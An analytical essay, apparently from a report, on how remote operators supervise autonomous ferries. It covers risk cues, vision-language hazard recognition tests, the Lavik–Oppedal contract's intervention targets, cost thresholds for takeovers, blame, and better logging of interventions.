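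A flag that raises the chance to 4.5% doesn't change the software's plan, so the operator who sent it sees the ferry holding 12 knots towards a kayak they are worried about. Many people would take control at that point. The software could always follow the flag, but then the flag would be an order, and the ferry would lose the benefit of its own calculation. Giving the operator no response would be the worst choice.

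A better response to the operator's flag would be "Flag received, holding 12 knots", with the reason and two buttons, one to slow down anyway and one to take control. The operator can then insist on a small precaution without steering the ship. The centre should record how often operators insist and how often they were right to. If they insist often and are usually right, that would mean the software gives their flags too little weight.

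### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies already use remote staff in a similar way. When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, for example because a lane is blocked, it can send a question to a staff member who can see through the car's cameras. The staff member gives advice about the scene or suggests a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the suggestion.

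The arrangement shows that a person can help a vehicle without controlling it, but the exchange starts only when the car's software detects that it needs help and sends a request. The kayak cue is meant for cases in which the software has detected nothing unusual. A car can also often wait at the roadside for an answer, while a ship may be unable to stop in time.

The questions also tend to concern whether the car may go on, so a wrong answer can remove caution that was justified. This is a reason to treat an operator's reassurance more strictly than a warning. Ships could usefully copy the form of these questions. A question such as "Is the flag on the blue buoy a diver's flag?" takes a few seconds to answer, and would suit an operator who has just turned from another ship much better than a request to take over.

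### Recognising the hazard on board

If software on the ship could recognise unusual dangers by itself, operators would need to send fewer cues. Christensen and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models are trained on so many pictures and documents that they may be able to interpret a sign or a fire without being programmed to do so.

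The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". An image editor had added the fires and signs to real pictures. Each model had to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and suggest an action. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with descriptions written by people. Recognising the hazard counted for half the score.

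The best model scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds to answer, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds. These scores are averages, and results varied widely by hazard. Across all the models, 64% of the answers about diver's flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. Some of these poor answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which sounds sensible, but the model hadn't recognised the danger. An operator who read only "proceeding with caution" couldn't tell that the model had missed the hazard.

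Choosing what to do was harder than describing the scene. The software drew up to 15 short tracks on the picture, and the model picked one or chose to stay put. At least 11 people judged the same options. The best model, using the majority of three attempts, made a choice that most of them found acceptable in 68% of the scenes. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the track furthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the 95% ranges overlap (52 to 80% for the model and 35 to 65% for the starboard rule), so the model's advantage is likely but not certain. In the ten fire scenes, simulated for a minute at 1 knot, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, with results ranging from 19.5 metres further to 0.9 metres closer.

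The team then ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver's flag. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. Because someone raised each alert by hand, the runs don't show whether the ship would have noticed the flag on its own. An operator's cue is meant to help the ship notice such things.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well recognise a diver's flag that they missed. The kayak would still be difficult because the software gave the model one still picture, in which a paddler who has just stopped looks the same as one who is resting. A model given video, or information about how kayakers in that fjord usually behave, could do better. A company should compare such a model with operators on the same recordings before deciding that it no longer needs their cues.

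The two approaches also combine well. The model could propose a hazard for the operator to confirm, or the operator could flag a kayak and the model could describe it to the planning software. In the second arrangement, any error in the model's description would change the operator's warning before it reached the ship.

### Delay, extra work and needless cues

A cue takes longer to affect the ferry than taking control does. A kayak 100 metres from the ferry's track can reach it in 65 seconds. If the operator takes 15 seconds to mark the kayak and the software takes five to make a new plan, the ferry has 45 seconds left to slow. If the cue had to pass through a model as slow as the one in the harbour runs, the new plan would take 30 seconds and the ferry would have only 20 left. Cues are therefore for dangers that are still developing. Once the kayak has turned, the operator needs either a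 button that stops the ferry at once or full control.

The extra work is mostly watching. Sending 63 flags for every 1,000 kayaks takes little effort, but to flag 70% of the kayaks that turn, operators have to look at all of them. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 kayaks take more than eight hours and yield 14 useful flags, or one for every 36 minutes of watching. This may be worth it for an operator who has one ferry and is watching anyway, but it doesn't justify making someone with three ships study every small craft nearby. For that person, the software should first pick out the kayaks whose turning would matter.

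Cues may also bring back over-intervention in another form. Because flagging a kayak takes less effort than taking control, operators will probably do it on weaker evidence. In the example, the selective operators cause 49 needless slowdowns per 1,000 kayaks. If each delays the ferry by two and a half minutes, the ferry loses about two hours. That is still better than 49 needless takeovers, each of which would occupy the operator and might make the encounter worse. But if operators who used to leave the ship alone began to flag every kayak, the ferry would either slow down for all of them or ignore the flags because they were no longer informative.

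If a risk cue is the only small way to intervene, operators will use it for other purposes too. Some might flag a harmless boat because they prefer the ferry to pass it at a greater distance. A risk cue would have been the wrong tool for the Storfjorden participants who took over only to start the ship's own manoeuvre sooner.

Centres should count needless cues separately from needless takeovers. Otherwise, a centre could report less over-intervention after introducing cues even though its ships were slowing down more often. As with alerts, the centre will know how many cues are needless long before it knows how many turning kayaks operators fail to flag.

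The last objection is that a cue blurs who is responsible. In an ordinary takeover, control passes directly from one party to the other, but on Christensen and colleagues' test vessel the operator and the software shared it for a set time. The operator's input counted at half strength when the joystick first moved, then rose to full strength as the software's fell to nothing. A risk cue is clearer than this shared control in one respect, because the software keeps control throughout.

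It is less clear what the operator still has to do after sending a flag. Someone who has flagged the kayak may assume the ferry is handling it and turn to another ship, while the software has found the flag too weak to act on. The BOAUT researchers worry about operators being blamed for failures they had no meaningful influence over, and an unanswered flag would put an operator in that position. The procedure should therefore state who has to act next. If the ferry confirms that it is slowing, the software is dealing with the kayak and the operator may look elsewhere. If it reports that it is holding 12 knots, the operator has to decide what to do, and the message should say by when.

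## How contracts, logs and blame change the decision to intervene

An operator who is unsure about a ship's plan may also think about how a takeover will look in the log, what it will cost the company, and who will get the blame if something goes wrong. Under a ferry contract in Norway, for example, the company can lose money if people take control too often. Automated service under the contract doesn't appear to have begun, so nobody can yet observe its effect on operators.

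### The Lavik–Oppedal contract

Lavik–Oppedal is a ferry crossing on the E39 road in western Norway. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration (Statens vegvesen) buys the service from the ferry company Fjord1. Under their January 2024 contract, four ferries will serve the route from 2026 to 2034. According to Fjord1 (2024), the contract describes 23 functions to automate, with fully automated solutions on all four ferries from 2027. A control centre on shore will monitor the ferries and be able to steer them remotely.

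The tender rules, Statens vegvesen's *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), gave 60 of 100 points for price, 30 for automation and 10 for feasibility. Three quarters of the automation score depended on the assessors' judgement of how robust each solution seemed, what the control centre could do and how little human intervention the solution needed. The other quarter depended on a form in which bidders committed to having particular functions working on each ferry by 1 January of a given year. These commitments were worth up to 7.5 points, enough to offset a price 12.5% above the lowest bid. A company that breaks them faces sanctions under the contract.

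The published figures for the sanctions come from an opinion piece by two critics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the safety researcher Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and the design professor Ole Andreas Alsos. *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* (Will the captain step in when a self-driving ferry fails?), published in Teknisk Ukeblad, says the company must log every human intervention in the automated functions. From 2027, at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, must pass without one. By 2034, the requirement rises to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days. If the company falls too far short, it loses NOK 12 million. The deduction grows every year and could total NOK 240 million.

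Fjord1 would lose this money, not the operator who took control. The company can't easily earn it back, because Statens vegvesen keeps the ticket income and pays Fjord1 a fixed fee.

Aalberg and Alsos don't say whether a takeover that prevented a collision would count against the target, or whether ordering a ferry to slow down counts as an intervention. If speed orders don't count, the company has a good reason to give its operators smaller ways to intervene. If they count as much as a takeover, the log will look no better when an operator slows the ferry instead of taking over.

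The contract period was due to start on 1 September 2026, but WorkBoat365 reported that automatic crossing and docking were planned for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028. Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* reports the launch of the third and fourth ferries and says that operation with minimal human intervention is still to come. If the plan holds, the first targets will apply to ferries that can cross and dock by themselves but may still need a person to deal with traffic. A coaster on a crossing course would then be a normal reason to take over. The company could meet the 10% target by automating its quietest departures, but the five consecutive days would be harder to arrange.

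### The case for the targets

Statens vegvesen doesn't appear to have answered the critics publicly, but it had earlier given its reasons for wanting automation. After consulting the industry, it named four benefits in its *Dialogkonferanse om digitalisering og automatisering av driften av riksveiferjesambandet Lavik-Oppedal* (2021): better service for travellers, more safety, lower emissions and lower costs. Staffing is another reason. *Prepared for the holiday queues*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives examples of ferry crossings that companies cancelled because they were short of crew or the crew had to rest.

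The authority also sees itself as a buyer large enough to change the industry. In Fjord1's announcement, the authority's ferry director, Dag Hole, says it used its purchasing power to promote zero-emission ferries and is now doing the same for automation.

These are reasons to automate, but the contract also needs a way to enforce bidders' promises. Without sanctions, a company could win points with big promises and then let its crews steer as before. A usage target is harder to evade than an inspection, because a docking system that works on the day of the test may still be too unreliable for crews to use in November. Aalberg and Alsos accept that Statens vegvesen probably wanted to press companies to supply good enough technology, and call this understandable.

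### What the critics expect

Aalberg and Alsos think the sanctions will matter when an operator is in doubt, perhaps with only a vague feeling that something is wrong. In those cases they expect operators to wait for stronger grounds before taking control. They don't expect anyone to ignore an obvious danger to protect the company's income.

They also want operators to practise, because skills fade and accidents tend to happen when a person has to take over from a machine. But that danger is also a reason to avoid needless takeovers, so it doesn't show that more takeovers would be safer overall.

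The argument assumes that the company passes the pressure on to its staff. A manager might display each operator's monthly takeovers, ask for explanations, or give the best shifts to people who rarely intervene. There is some evidence of this kind of effect on ferries, where Aalberg and Alsos saw in earlier research that pressure from contracts influenced crews' choices, such as whether to sail slightly faster to keep to the timetable. Nobody has yet tested whether similar pressure makes remote operators slower to take control.

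### A charge on every takeover

The cost rule for alerts and takeovers can show how large the effect might be. Let L be what a takeover costs the operator in trouble at work, on the same scale as the harm from the two errors. The operator pays L whether or not the takeover was needed, so taking control is the cheaper choice when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false + L

which rearranges to:

p > (C_false + L) / (C_false + C_miss)

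With the earlier costs of 1 for a needless takeover and 50 for a missed danger, the threshold without a charge is 1/51, or about 2%. A charge of 4 raises it to 5/51, or about 10%.

Suppose the ferry's operator thinks there is an 8% chance that the ferry has no plan to avoid the coaster. The average loss is 4 from holding back and 0.92 from taking over, so the operator should take over. The charge raises the average loss from taking over to 4.92, so the operator holds back. At a 90% chance of danger, the average loss is 45 from holding back and 4.1 from taking over, including the charge, so the operator still takes over. This result is consistent with Aalberg and Alsos's view that a moderate charge affects only the doubtful cases. However, the size of the charge is invented, and nobody has measured L in a real centre.

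An obvious remedy is to charge only for takeovers that turn out to have been needless. This helps much less than one might expect. The threshold becomes:

(C_false + L) / (C_false + L + C_miss)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 5/55, or about 9%. The improvement is small because, as under the basic rule, most sensible takeovers in doubtful cases turn out to be needless. To restore the 2% threshold, the company has to excuse every takeover that was reasonable given what the operator knew.

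The Lavik–Oppedal contract doesn't charge a fixed amount for each takeover, so L would vary during the year. If 95% of departures have run without intervention and the target is 80%, one more takeover costs the company nothing. If the company is about to miss the target in December, a single takeover could trigger the whole deduction. Once an operator has taken over during a departure, the rule also gives them no reason to hand control back, because that departure no longer counts as automated.

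The requirement for consecutive days puts the most pressure on operators not to take over. Suppose a ferry makes 20 departures a day, with one encounter on each, and 5 encounters in 1,000 need an intervention. Even if operators took over only when necessary, a given 20-day stretch would have a 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing without a takeover. A company has many chances in a year to complete such a run, but an operator who feels uneasy on the nineteenth day would know that a takeover would end a run that was almost complete.

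### Blame

Fear of blame can push operators in the opposite direction. If they expect to be blamed for a collision they failed to prevent, the personal cost of a miss rises by some amount B, which lowers the threshold:

(C_false + L) / (C_false + C_miss + B)

To cancel a charge of 4 in the example, B would have to be 204, about four times the harm of the miss itself. If the company then removed the charge but the fear of blame remained, the threshold would drop to 0.4% and operators would take over far too often. Blame is therefore a poor way to offset a badly designed target.

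Blame can also add to the pressure not to act. Suppose 1% of needless takeovers end badly and the operator rates the blame for such an outcome at 200. This adds 2 to the expected loss from a needless takeover, and the threshold for intervening rises to about 6% without the contract charge, or 13% with it. Whether an operator fears blame more for a needless takeover or for a missed danger probably depends on what other people can see. Every takeover leaves an entry in the log, while a missed danger usually passes without damage and leaves no trace. An operator may therefore feel the pressure against takeovers every week and fear missing a collision only now and then.

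In Aarset's article, Alsos describes a tendency in the maritime sector to hold the captain responsible even when technology or the organisation contributed to an accident. The BOAUT researchers' worry about unfair blame is therefore realistic. Under the MASS Code, a single master is responsible in every mode of operation, so it is clear whom to ask first, but this doesn't establish what the master could have done.

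Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these questions by distinguishing four meanings of "responsible". Someone may be a cause of an event, have a task or duty attached to their role, be liable under the law, or be morally responsible. Software can be a cause and have tasks, but they assume it can't have legal or moral duties. People and institutions can have both, so the ferry company and the software supplier may be legally or morally responsible, as well as the operator.

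To identify causes, they suggest asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. Suppose the faulty ferry hits the coaster after an alert that left the operator 90 seconds to act, when the operator needed three minutes. The software fault, the late alert and the operator's inaction can all be causes. Being a cause is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either.

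Porter and colleagues also propose four criteria for a fair role. Its duties should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They give instant takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic expectation. The ferry's operator could not have done the task in the time available. If a manager had also asked for fewer takeovers that month, the operator's duties would have conflicted too. An investigator applying these criteria would look at the people who designed the job before criticising the operator.

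The law may apply a similar test. Porter and colleagues explain that a duty of care is judged by what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done, although some legal duties are absolute and make no allowance for effort or cost. A remote operator should be compared with someone who had the same display, the same alert and the same other ships to watch. Few people have done this job, so a court would have little established practice to go by. A record of what was on the screen could count for or against the operator, depending on whether they acted sensibly.

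### What a count of takeovers hides

Tests of driverless cars show how intervention counts can mislead. For years, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. People ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, although the companies drove on different roads and judged for themselves which takeovers met the definition. A company could improve its figure by driving on easier streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

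Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, was more useful because it gave some idea of how much the drivers had contributed, not just how often they took over. Drivers had taken over for safety 69 times, and Google simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. In 13 of the simulations, the car hit something. Some of the other 56 takeovers may still have been justified, since a near miss can also be a good reason to take over.

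For ships, the earlier example of Anna and Bjørn shows that a count leaves out information. Suppose they each supervise 2,000 departures, with one encounter per departure, and 20 of the encounters need an intervention.

| Operator | Departures without a takeover | Needless takeovers | Dangerous encounters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who takes over only when needed | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | 59% | 792 | 1 |
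| Bjørn | 94% | 99 | 8 |
| Someone who never takes over | 100% | 0 | 20 |

Under an 80% target, Anna fails and the other three pass. The person who never takes over has the best figure and the worst safety record. The table also supports the target in one respect, because a good operator on a reliable ship passes easily and could still use many departures for practice. The pressure becomes serious if the software needs help on, say, 15% of departures. The company would then have few takeovers left for doubtful cases, even though its operators would have more reason to doubt the ship.

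A falling count is just as hard to interpret. If Anna became less attentive and caught only 60% of the dangerous encounters, her needed takeovers would fall from 19 to 12. They would also fall to about 12 if her attention stayed the same but the software improved and produced 13 dangerous plans instead of 20. A company that looked only at the log might see an improvement in both cases.

Takeover counts still help engineers find faults. If 30 of 40 takeovers happen while ferries are docking in a crosswind, the engineers can start by checking how the system handles those dockings.

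### A log that records the need

A better log would record what the ship was going to do. When an operator takes control, the system should automatically save the planned track, the traffic the plan accounted for, the sensor data, the alerts and the operator's display. After the encounter, the operator would pick a reason for taking over from a short list and could add a sentence. Asking for the reason earlier would take attention away from the traffic.

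A reviewer then replays the encounter with and without the takeover, as in the earlier simulator comparison. The two entries below use the ferry and the coaster.

| | Ferry with the software fault | Working ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's action | Turned 40° to starboard after 2:30 | Turned 40° to starboard after 1:00 |
| Operator's reason | "The ferry hadn't turned" | "I wanted to turn earlier" |
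| Ship's plan | Straight ahead, coaster missing | Turn 40° to starboard at 2:00 |
| Passing distance under the ship's plan | 0.05 miles | 0.46 miles |
| Passing distance after the takeover | 0.40 miles | 0.56 miles |
| Was the takeover needed? | Yes | No |
| Was it reasonable given the display? | Yes | Yes, if the display didn't show the planned turn |
| What should change | Repair the software | Show the planned turn and let the operator start it early |

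In a plain count, these entries would be identical. Reviewers judge separately whether the intervention was needed, which helps engineers judge the ship, and whether it was reasonable, which determines whether the operator deserves criticism. The reviewer should be someone who doesn't manage the contract or the operators' pay, because anyone who does has a reason to find that the ship's plan was safe.

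The log also has to cover departures on which nobody intervened, since these contain the missed dangers. Bjørn had 1,889 departures without a takeover, eight of them with a missed danger, so a random sample of 100 has only about a 35% chance of including even one of the eight. Software should therefore search every departure for signs of trouble, such as ships that passed too close, late turns, and vessels that were on the radar but missing from the plan. The reviewer can then examine the cases it finds, along with a random sample in case the search overlooks something.

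### Targets that don't reward silence

Statens vegvesen could keep a demanding target but measure the share of departures on which the ship's own plan was safe throughout, instead of the share without an intervention. In the example, 20 of the 2,000 plans were unsafe, so the company would score 99% with any of the four operators, whether or not they took over. The operator would no longer have to weigh the charge L, but the company would still lose money if its software produced bad plans.

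This target would cost more to run. The company would gain if nobody discovered an unsafe plan, so an independent reviewer would need access to the complete records. Experts will also disagree about some plans, and the contract would have to specify what happens in those cases. Leaving them out of the score seems better than counting them against the company, because they are weak evidence about the technology.

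Other simple targets have the same weakness as a takeover count. If the contract penalised requests for help, a supplier could improve the score by making the software request help less often, including when it should. A company could also reduce needless takeovers by hiring people like Bjørn. Any contract that limits needless takeovers therefore also needs to limit missed dangers.

If the current targets stay in force, Fjord1 can still shield its operators from much of the pressure. It could avoid comparing individuals by number of takeovers, leave takeovers out of pay and promotion decisions, and state in writing that an operator in doubt may intervene. It could also plan to exceed the required share by a wide margin, so that no single departure matters much in December. Statens vegvesen could help by agreeing that scheduled practice and takeovers that were reasonable at the time won't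 break a run of consecutive days.
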